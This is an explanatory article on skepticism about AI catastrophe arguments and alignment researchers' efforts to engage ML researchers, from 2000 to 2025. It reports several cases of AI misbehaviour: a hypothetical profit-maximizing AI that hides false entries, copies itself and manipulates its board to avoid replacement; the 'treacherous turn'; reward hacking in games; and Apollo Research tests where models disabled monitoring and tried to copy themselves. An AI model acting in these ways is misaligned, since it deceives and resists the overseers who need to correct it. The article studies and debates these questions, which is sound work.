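# Skepticism about AI risk arguments and alignment researchers' attempts to answer it

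## The argument in dispute and what counts as engagement

Skepticism about AI risk is the view that warnings of an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe are wrong, unproven or too remote to act on. Skeptics mainly dispute the misalignment argument, which is that highly capable AI systems may pursue unintended goals, resist correction and so cause a catastrophe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of the argument in the 2000s and early 2010s. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

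Experts still disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it below 1%. People who are worried about the risk are often told to convince the researchers who doubt them. Whether they have tried depends on which part of the argument a doubter rejects and on what counts as trying.

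### Two overlapping groups

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. An ML researcher is anyone who publishes or works in the field, whatever their view of the risk. An alignment researcher is someone whose research aims to prevent misalignment in advanced AI systems. Many alignment researchers are also ML researchers.

Silva and Oduro (2026) measured the overlap in *Whose Safety?* by having language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on ML, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and 97% of them appeared at the mainstream ML and language conferences. By that count alignment work is now part of ML, though the safety category also includes security and misuse. Someone who studies how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions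 need not believe that AI will ever escape control. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with deceptive AI, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) likewise treats the peer-reviewed work as a natural extension of safety practice in older engineering fields.

Most ML researchers do no safety work, yet Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, complains that the public still treats them as authorities on safety. Silva and Oduro, who criticize the safety community from an AI ethics perspective, describe it as insular, having developed mainly outside universities with its own vocabulary and canon.

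### The misalignment argument in five premises

Its defenders state the argument in many ways. Most versions need something like these steps:

1. People will build AI systems that plan, act in the world and outperform humans at work that confers power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Designers cannot state exactly what they want, or reliably train it into a system, so some of these systems will pursue goals nobody intended.
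3. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, and gaining money, computing power and influence. This is instrumental convergence.
4. People who notice the fault and try to correct the system or shut it down may fail, because a system that seeks those means has reason to resist and may be able to.
5. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

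Suppose a board of directors puts an AI in charge of a company and tells it to maximize profit. The system can negotiate, write software and move money (premise 1). The board wanted honest profit from satisfied customers, but training rewarded reported profit, and the system has learned to raise that instead (premise 2). Having more cash and computers and staying in charge would help it do so, and would help just as much if the board had asked for market share or cheap medicines (premise 3). Then an auditor finds false entries and the board decides to replace the system. Being replaced would stop it from raising reported profit, so it has a reason to hide the entries, copy itself elsewhere or turn the directors against one another (premise 4). So far this is corporate fraud, and it becomes a catastrophe only if such systems are so capable, or so widespread, that nobody can undo what they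 do (premise 5).

The best-known careful version is by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises, each with a deadline of 2070. He makes the incentive to build such systems a step of its own, and he puts a threshold on the misbehavior: systems must seek power in ways that do serious harm, for instance more than a trillion dollars of damage in all. He assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so that the probabilities multiply:

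P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

Carlsmith's total came to about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. The multiplication also explains how reasonable people can reach very different totals. Someone who gives each of the five premises above 80% arrives at 33%, but lowering just one premise to 10% drops the total to 4%. A person can therefore accept four of the five premises and still be a skeptic, at least about this route to disaster. Carlsmith says this route is only one version of the worry.

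Versions of the argument differ in ways that matter to a critic. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) include an "intelligence explosion" in their reconstruction, a runaway process in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Carlsmith puts much less weight on that process, so refuting it may not refute his version. Swoboda and colleagues also take existential risk to mean chiefly extinction, while Carlsmith takes it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His scenario ends with nearly everyone permanently disempowered, which some people might survive.

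Of the five premises, the argument depends most on instrumental convergence, and it is easy to slide from a weak form of this premise to a strong one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help an agent reach almost any goal, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that agents will therefore pursue power. The third, which the argument needs, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad remarks that money would serve most of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

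The usual answer is that an AI might lack those other cares because, according to premise 2, training instills goals badly. In one small example, a program rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, a program trained to open chests with keys began hoarding keys. Thorstad accepts the examples but denies that they scale, because these were very simple systems and a modern language model understands why such behavior is wrong. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give every living human a tumor to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is limited evidence, since the exchange suggests that the model knows what people value, while premise 2 is about which goals will steer a system when it acts. But his logical point still holds that anyone who argues from "power is useful" to "AI will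 take over" needs to explain the steps between.

### Which premise a skeptic rejects

Yampolskiy classified more than thirty objections, from "Too Far" to "Let the Smarter Beings Win". He wrote as an advocate, to reduce skepticism. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) goes further and sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". This presumes that the objections are wrong, whereas sorting them by premise leaves open who is right.

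Some skeptics dispute premise 1 because they think that AI of the required kind is impossible, or so far off that nobody can usefully prepare for it. In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared safety work at that stage to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. He defined AGI as AI that beats the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The statement combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities, and the forecast is the part that events could most easily prove wrong. Yampolskiy addresses the judgment by arguing that safety methods may take longer to develop than AGI itself.

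Others expect very capable systems but think these will be tools with no goals of their own, in which case premise 3 does not apply. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives, while 51% expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Respondents who held the tool view also tended to believe that one can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field infers two rival pictures of AI, one of a controllable tool and the other of an uncontrollable agent. Only about one in ten of the people he approached replied, so his percentages are a rough guide to the views of ML researchers at large. Carlsmith answers the tool view partly on economic grounds, arguing that systems that plan are more useful and that companies will want to build them.

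A third group of skeptics accepts that faults will occur but expects ordinary development to remove them. They argue that engineers test products before release, and that systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, so people will learn from the small failures. These skeptics reject premise 2 if they expect engineers to repair the goal in training, and premise 4 if they expect engineers to catch the misbehavior afterward. In the company example, they are right if the auditor finds the false entries while the system is still weak. But people will learn very little from small failures if the system becomes good at deceiving auditors before anyone sees a warning.

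The last group need not reject any premise, but they think that people's misuse of AI, or the harm AI already does, matters more. Those concerned about misuse are easier to misread. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen may expect a catastrophe and still think the misalignment argument is weak, so a survey that covers only "catastrophe from AI" will count that person among the worried.

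Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms such as bias, surveillance and misinformation. They include the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who also finds the extinction claim very unlikely. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a causal claim, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate policy. They find the causal evidence weak and suggest that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. The safety and ethics research communities are largely separate, however. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship through 6,442 papers and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within a single community.

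A skeptic's conclusion seldom shows which of these positions led to it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the reasoning of public speakers on AI risk, including LeCun and Yampolskiy, into chains of premises. The median chain had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one that the speaker never stated. Some skeptics may object to the style of argument more than to any step in it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many ML researchers have conservative standards of evidence that make claims about extinction hard to argue for.

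### From exposure to joint investigation

Most attempts to persuade researchers don't involve asking them anything. The least demanding kind is exposure, in which a researcher reads an essay or attends a talk and nobody hears the reaction. In a small test of exposure, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions shifted toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

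Explaining an argument means setting it out for a particular listener and clearing up misunderstandings, but only the explainer gives reasons. Engagement, in the sense that matters when someone is accused of not having tried, begins when each side hears and answers the other's reasons. If the skeptic says that auditors would catch the company's AI, the alignment researcher has to explain why they might not, and may have to concede part of the point.

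Joint investigation goes a step further. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to find the source of their disagreement. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would change one side's view. In the company example, the two sides might first write down which result would change whose view. They would then give a model control of a simulated firm, reward it for reported profit, and watch whether it hides losses from an inspector.

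Success can also mean either changing what researchers believe or changing what they work on. A researcher may accept the argument and carry on with the same work. In a comment on Bensinger's LessWrong essay *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory recalls that raising AGI safety even over lunch was a faux pas. The commenter says that engineers learn from social feedback which problems are their responsibility, and that good arguments do little. This is one person's memory, but Field's figures also suggest that people agree readily: 77% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. Work can also change without a change in belief. The growth in safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted came mostly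 in interpretability, attack testing and training methods, which a company might fund simply to sell a better product.

Whether alignment researchers have tried to answer the skeptics depends on what counts as trying. They clearly have if books, talks and open letters count, but the record is much shorter if it includes only exchanges in which the researcher also had to answer objections. This is partly because of how critics have made their case. Swoboda and colleagues observe that it has appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and seldom in scholarly work that an opponent could answer point by point. Any judgment of the results also depends on whether "results" means changed opinions or changed research.

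People who have looked at the record interpret it in four ways. Some conclude that most ML researchers have never heard the argument in a form they could judge. Others point to conversations that shifted some participants' views. A third, less hopeful reading is that people who know the argument well still disagree about it. Finally, some critics object that alignment researchers chose the vocabulary, the questions and the standard of a good answer for the whole discussion.

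## Attempts to reach the machine-learning profession, 2000 to 2025

In the early 2000s, people who worried about misalignment wrote mainly for one another. Between 2014 and 2017 they approached ML researchers directly, through conferences and technical papers. From 2023, many turned to governments and the general public. Few of these efforts gave skeptical researchers a way to respond. When AI researchers first met as a profession to discuss the subject, they left with plans to reassure people outside the profession.

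### A mailing list and an institute

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other startling technologies, to February 6, 2000. That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to the institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

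The early audience was small and already interested. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a short memoir by a former member of the mailing list, describes members arguing over whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default, first by email and later in a chat room. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. Other members included the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The memoirist came to agree with Yudkowsky but says that some of the others never did. Members engaged with each other's reasons, but very few of the people who published in ML took part.

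The Singularity Institute did try to reach more people. In 2004 its staff used their newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, to introduce Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, as advocacy director. His job was to represent the institute at conferences and write for a wider audience. From 2006 the institute also ran an annual Singularity Summit, where the speakers included the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun. But the institute, now called MIRI, describes its main work between 2006 and 2012 as building communities around existential risk and better reasoning. The best known of these became the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009.

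MIRI says its outreach before 2023 was mostly to technical people, meaning people who might do useful alignment work. That is closer to recruitment than to debate, since a recruiter can move on from a skeptic without answering the objections that someone trying to change a profession's mind would have to answer.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The profession took up the question on its own initiative. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun, but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

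The panel split into three groups, which covered short-term problems, law and ethics, and "pace, concerns, control". Members corresponded for several months and then met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. They chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safeguards for genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent decision, while AI had progressed gracefully and, in the view of many AI researchers, disappointingly slowly.

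The panel was "overall skeptical" of the misalignment argument. Members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also wanted more research on verifying the behavior of complex systems. Some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

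The panel's verdict shows that leading researchers had considered the general idea of runaway AI and found it implausible, but it is much weaker evidence of what they thought of premises 2 and 3. Horvitz and Selman's report mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil, novels and films about robots, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. It does not mention instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. The members may have discussed the idea without the chairs including it in the report.

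The panel was also divided. David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, later told a LessWrong reader by email that many people had supported the reassuring passage. But he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and he was trying his hardest to bring one about. Horvitz told an interviewer that he had mixed feelings.

The panel presented its findings to the profession before releasing them to the public. The program of IJCAI (2009), the main international AI conference, sets aside an hour on July 15 for the findings. Five years later, in the memo *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new standing project at Stanford University back to the panel. The panel's lasting product was therefore the practice of periodic review by senior researchers.

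Opinion had also begun to shift by then. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed the change mainly to progress in the field, above all in machine perception, which had finally begun to work.

### Kruel's emailed questions

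Alexander Kruel, a volunteer who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing AI researchers in 2011 to ask what they thought of the risk. He had donated to the Singularity Institute because he thought its concern deserved study, but he found Omohundro's paper unconvincing. He thought Omohundro had assumed his conclusion by starting with an AI that takes every goal to its logical extreme.

Kruel told his correspondents that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, and he offered them further reading. He asked when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and whether such a system could quickly improve itself far beyond that level. He also asked how likely human extinction would be if people built a self-modifying AI that was "not provably non-dangerous".

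*Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, counts 37 interviews. Among the 20 people who gave full numerical answers to the first question, the median dates for human-level AI were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. AI Impacts says the series ended around 2012, while *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, a page on LessWrong, gives 2013.

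The short answers ranged from contempt to resignation. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous. Tim Finin put it at one in a thousand, and Peter Gacs at nearly 1%. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought that whether any survived would depend on whether "our robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

The longer answers are more useful because they reveal which premise each person rejected:

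- Paul Cohen put the risk near zero from where he stood, since AI with general competence was still far out of reach (premise 1). He expected people to wreck their own universities and go to war over water and land first.
- Kevin Korb saw every prospect that an AI, if anyone managed to build one, would behave reasonably toward humans (premise 2).
- William Uther answered that researchers were building tools that carry out tasks, "not artificial self-motivation" (premise 3), and that it isn't hard to build in an off switch (premise 4).
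- J. Storrs Hall thought extinction conceivable, but only if some military had made the AI part of a doomsday weapon. That is misuse.

Several researchers also objected to the question. Pei Wang compared the demand for provably friendly AI to asking the Wright brothers for a provably safe airplane before they built one. He argued that an adaptive system depends on its upbringing as much as on its design, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. Uther called the questions poorly specified, and Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh set them aside to challenge their assumptions first. These objections had some basis, because Kruel's definition of "badly done" AI included any self-modifying AI without a mathematical safety proof, and few engineers would expect to prove that a complex machine is safe. Kruel later replaced a question about making AI provably friendly with one about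 how important it was to research the risks beforehand.

One respondent, Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century. He said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that anyone could do much abstract safety work before understanding how such a system would work. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might already be in an arms race.

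Kruel's correspondents could answer at whatever length they liked, and Uther went through two sets of questions. Most later campaigns offered less engagement than this. The exchanges rarely went further, since Kruel was not a researcher who could defend the argument in detail, and he sometimes asked the Singularity Institute how to respond. Some LessWrong readers feared that his emails looked odd enough to put researchers off the subject. Others complained that the forum was being uncharitable to experts who knew more about ML than its members. Kruel's sample was also far from typical of the profession. Of the 27 participants whom AI Impacts classified, ten worked on artificial general intelligence, a rare specialty at the time.

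### From Bostrom's book to Puerto Rico

The argument reached a much larger public in 2014, when Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, argued that an AI can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and he set out the case for instrumental convergence. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong goal cooperates while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it, and changes its behavior only once it is strong enough to resist. If that is right, good behavior in testing is weak evidence of safety. The book is a philosophical treatment of hypothetical systems and contains little about the neural networks that ML researchers were training at the time.

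Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the same concern to the profession. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, so critics couldn't credibly say that he didn't know the field. In the spring of 2014 he wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. That November, in a contribution to the website Edge, he described the problem in terms familiar to ML researchers. A system that optimizes over *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because even a tiny gain on the objective outweighs any loss on something the objective leaves out. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the result can be very bad for them, even if the system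 is neither conscious nor malicious.

Edge had asked several people to comment on the same subject, so Russell was writing among critics who could answer him. Bostrom's book did not include replies from critics, though it received a great many reviews.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark and four others had founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies, along with Bostrom and others who had written about AI risk. The organizers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. Afterward they published an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", together with a list of research topics.

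Thousands of people signed the letter, including Horvitz, Selman and Tom Dietterich from the 2009 panel, the founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, three leaders of the deep learning revival. LeCun's signature suggests how little the letter committed anyone to. It doesn't mention extinction. It describes AI as hugely promising and recommends that researchers avoid "potential pitfalls" while pursuing the benefits, so a person could reject every premise after the first and still sign it. Its list of topics did include the long-term problem of controlling advanced systems, alongside law, employment and software verification.

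The meeting's one measurable result was funding. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and that summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. For the first time, a substantial number of academics could do safety research with money from people worried about the long term, whether or not the academics shared that worry.

### Scott Alexander's list

After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates voiced concern, skeptics commonly replied that none of them worked in AI. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in May 2015 with a list of AI researchers who took the risk seriously. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), an FLI post by one of its founders, reproduces his criteria. He included only full professors at good universities with highly cited papers, or respected scientists at large companies. Each also had to have made several strong statements supporting some view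 about extreme risk or a near-term singularity.

Alexander's list is a sound answer to the claim that no serious researcher worries about AI, but it cannot show how common the worry is, because he searched for people who had expressed it. Some of the people he listed had written books on the subject, while others had only said that it was important and deserved further study.

Alexander also found that believers and skeptics held surprisingly similar views. Both thought that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning research would be foolish, and both wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary problems. Krakovna found this encouraging. The two camps agreed about what to do in 2015 because the proposal required so little. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both favor a handful of research grants. Their disagreement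 would matter once people proposed measures that required larger sacrifices, as they did in 2023.

### Restating the worry as ML problems

A graduate student in ML needs publishable results within a year or two, and in 2015 a student who found Bostrom convincing had little idea what to work on. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley suggested research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design, and argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

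"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would be slower, which is a harmful side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess or switch off its cameras, which is reward hacking. Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback which objects on the floor are trash. It shouldn't experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. For each problem, the paper reviewed existing research and suggested experiments.

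ML researchers could answer this pitch as they normally answer each other, by publishing something better. Thousands of later papers cite the work. Experiments followed quickly. In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the route, so the agent abandoned the race and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players. In 2017 DeepMind researchers built small grid-shaped test worlds, including one in which an agent could disable its own off switch. Standard learning algorithms of the day did not solve them satisfactorily.

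The translation omitted part of the argument. Reward hacking and side effects belong to premise 2, the difficulty of specifying and instilling a goal. Instrumental convergence and resistance to correction are not among the five problems, so a researcher could work on all five for years without forming an opinion about premises 3 to 5. The omission probably helped the paper succeed.

FLI held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. This time the organizers asked the attendees to agree on principles. They circulated a draft, collected comments, had small groups revise the wording, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported. More than a thousand AI researchers later signed them. One principle is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact.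 Another is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because there is no consensus.

The principles gave ML researchers more influence over the text than any other large public effort did. The 90% rule, though, removed the claims that people disagreed about. A skeptic could support planning "commensurate with" the expected impact while believing that impact to be negligible. Compared with the AAAI report, the principles show that by 2017 many researchers were willing to name existential risk as a proper subject for the profession, but they don't show how likely anyone thought it was.

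### Short arguments and open letters

In spring 2022 Dan Hendrycks and several colleagues announced a competition on LessWrong, with $20,000 in prizes, for one-sentence and one-paragraph arguments that AI safety matters. They wanted versions for policymakers, technology executives and ML researchers. Contestants were writing for a community that already agreed with them, and they did not have to test their arguments on skeptics. That same year Vael Gates was using a much slower method, interviewing nearly a hundred AI researchers one at a time.

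In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed it. No major laboratory announced a pause. Unlike earlier proposals, this one required a substantial sacrifice, and the agreement that Alexander had described in 2015 ended. LeCun and Ng, who had both been willing to discuss the long-term future of AI in earlier forums, soon held an online discussion to explain why they opposed the pause.

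The letter also drew an objection from people it cited. Its first reference was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru and others. Bender, Gebru and the other listed co-authors responded with a statement rejecting the letter's focus on hypothetical future minds and asking for regulation of the companies' present conduct. FLI had used their work to support a case they thought misguided, and would have learned this by talking to them beforehand.

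Yudkowsky did not sign the letter either, because he thought its demands were far too modest. He wrote in *TIME* magazine that governments should stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely. MIRI says that the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and that its staff were surprised by how reasonably non-specialists reacted.

The extinction statement of May 2023 was even shorter. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, asked people to sign a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed when it appeared, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but not LeCun.

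The sentence gives no reasons for its claim. It doesn't mention misalignment, so a person who worries only about misuse could sign it in good conscience. The organizers explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to open up discussion and let everyone see how many others were concerned. The former laboratory researcher who remembered AI safety as a faux pas over lunch described the same problem. If researchers keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to laugh, a list of eminent names may help more than another essay would. MIRI considered the statement, and Hinton's and Bengio's public warnings, pivotal in making extinction a respectable topic within ML.

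Bengio was one of the few public advocates who gave readers a way to express disagreement. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long post on his website, begins with a poll for AI and policy experts. He suggests that people consider a series of better-defined events that could together produce a catastrophe, rather than try to predict the catastrophe directly. He took the poll first and invited everyone with relevant expertise to follow. This format can at least locate a disagreement, since a person who ends with a low overall estimate can see which step lowered it.

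### Turning to governments and the public

At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and it had been encouraged by how ordinary people and politicians reacted in 2023. Its new objective was an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

ML researchers played a smaller part in this plan. In a communications strategy published that May, MIRI named policymakers as its main audience, followed by their advisers and the public. It would have liked to reach recognized AI experts more broadly, but it did not expect to convince a supermajority of them and did not think it needed to. MIRI reasoned that elected officials answer to voters and that a government can stop a laboratory whether or not its staff agree.

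The same document gives the best reason for not giving up on technical people. MIRI wanted to keep talking to them as a way of "putting ourselves on trial", and only a technical audience could hold it to a high enough standard. A false argument can persuade a voter as easily as a true one, but a researcher who trains models every day may notice that a step doesn't work. Persuading the public is therefore weak evidence that the argument is right, and an organization that hears mainly from the public loses one of its better chances to discover a mistake.

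Lisa Thiergart, who was at MIRI, disagreed with its new order of priorities. In a note to the January announcement, she wrote that stronger technical arguments, ideally grounded in experiments, were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She would have aimed the technical arguments at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories, and she expected more from a research consensus on the risks than from regulation in the next one to three years.

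MIRI's leadership believed that experiments were of limited use for the central claim. MIRI supported other groups that built demonstrations of worrying behavior, but it held that nobody could safely demonstrate the capabilities that concerned it most, because by then it would be too late. This follows from the treacherous turn, but it is hard for an empirical scientist to accept, since it means skeptics should not expect the decisive evidence in advance. Other alignment researchers tested the intermediate steps. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that in one staged task, some leading models tried to disable a monitoring mechanism after finding that it kept them from their goal. In another, some tried to copy themselves elsewhere after learning that their operators meant to replace them. Apollo had strongly instructed the models to pursue their goal in most of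 these tests, so the results show more about whether models can behave this way than about how often they would.

MIRI's plan included a short book for general audiences, backed by an online reference for the details. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds superintelligent AI with present methods, humanity will go extinct, and that governments must therefore prevent everyone from doing so. The book became a bestseller. Its best-known endorsements came from people outside ML, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

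The authors were not writing for ML researchers, and much of the detailed criticism came from people who already worked or wrote on AI risk. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the alignment group Redwood Research, thought the book's first two parts were the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience and hoped more people would read them. He was still not persuaded of the book's thesis, because he thought the authors had left out crucial counterarguments. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that their story relies on a very sudden leap in capability that they do little to defend. The online supplement answers many common objections, which helps readers whose doubts the authors foresaw, but the authors learn nothing from readers with other doubts.

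The last large appeal of the period was FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and eventually more than 100,000 others. In a poll FLI published alongside it, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

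The statement would keep the ban in force until there was both strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and under control. A skeptic who thinks the danger is imaginary would see no reason to wait for that consensus, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would not expect it for decades. The campaigners had mostly stopped trying to persuade the profession by then, but under their proposal the ban could not be lifted without its broad agreement.

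## Exchanges with prominent critics and the complaint that they were one-sided

Between 2008 and 2025 several well-known critics argued with alignment researchers in public and at length. These exchanges came much closer to engagement than the open letters did. In most of them neither side changed its position much, though one critic later changed his mind and the last pair of opponents wrote an essay together. Other critics reject the terms of the discussion, objecting to where alignment researchers publish, how their surveys word questions, who funds the work and which harms it leaves out.

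### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion so fast that one project's AI might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, before any rival could catch up. He thought the future would then depend on that one system's goals.

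Hanson, an economist, began with a parable. Toolmakers also use tools, and some tools help to improve one another. A start-up promises to improve a whole set of these tools in secret until it can outcompete the rest of the economy, and Hanson asked whether anyone should invest in it. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who helped invent the computer mouse and on-screen editing in the 1960s, partly so that his own team could invent faster. The tools spread to everyone, and Engelbart's laboratory did not come to dominate the economy.

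Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the most important part of the work, the inventors' own thinking, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve its thinking directly. He also pointed to evolution, where a fairly small change in brain design separated humans from chimpanzees and gave humans control of the planet. Hanson answered that economists had tested their ideas about growth against history, while Yudkowsky was relying on new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. He also thought that a capable mind consists largely of many separate pieces of knowledge, which no single project could accumulate quickly.

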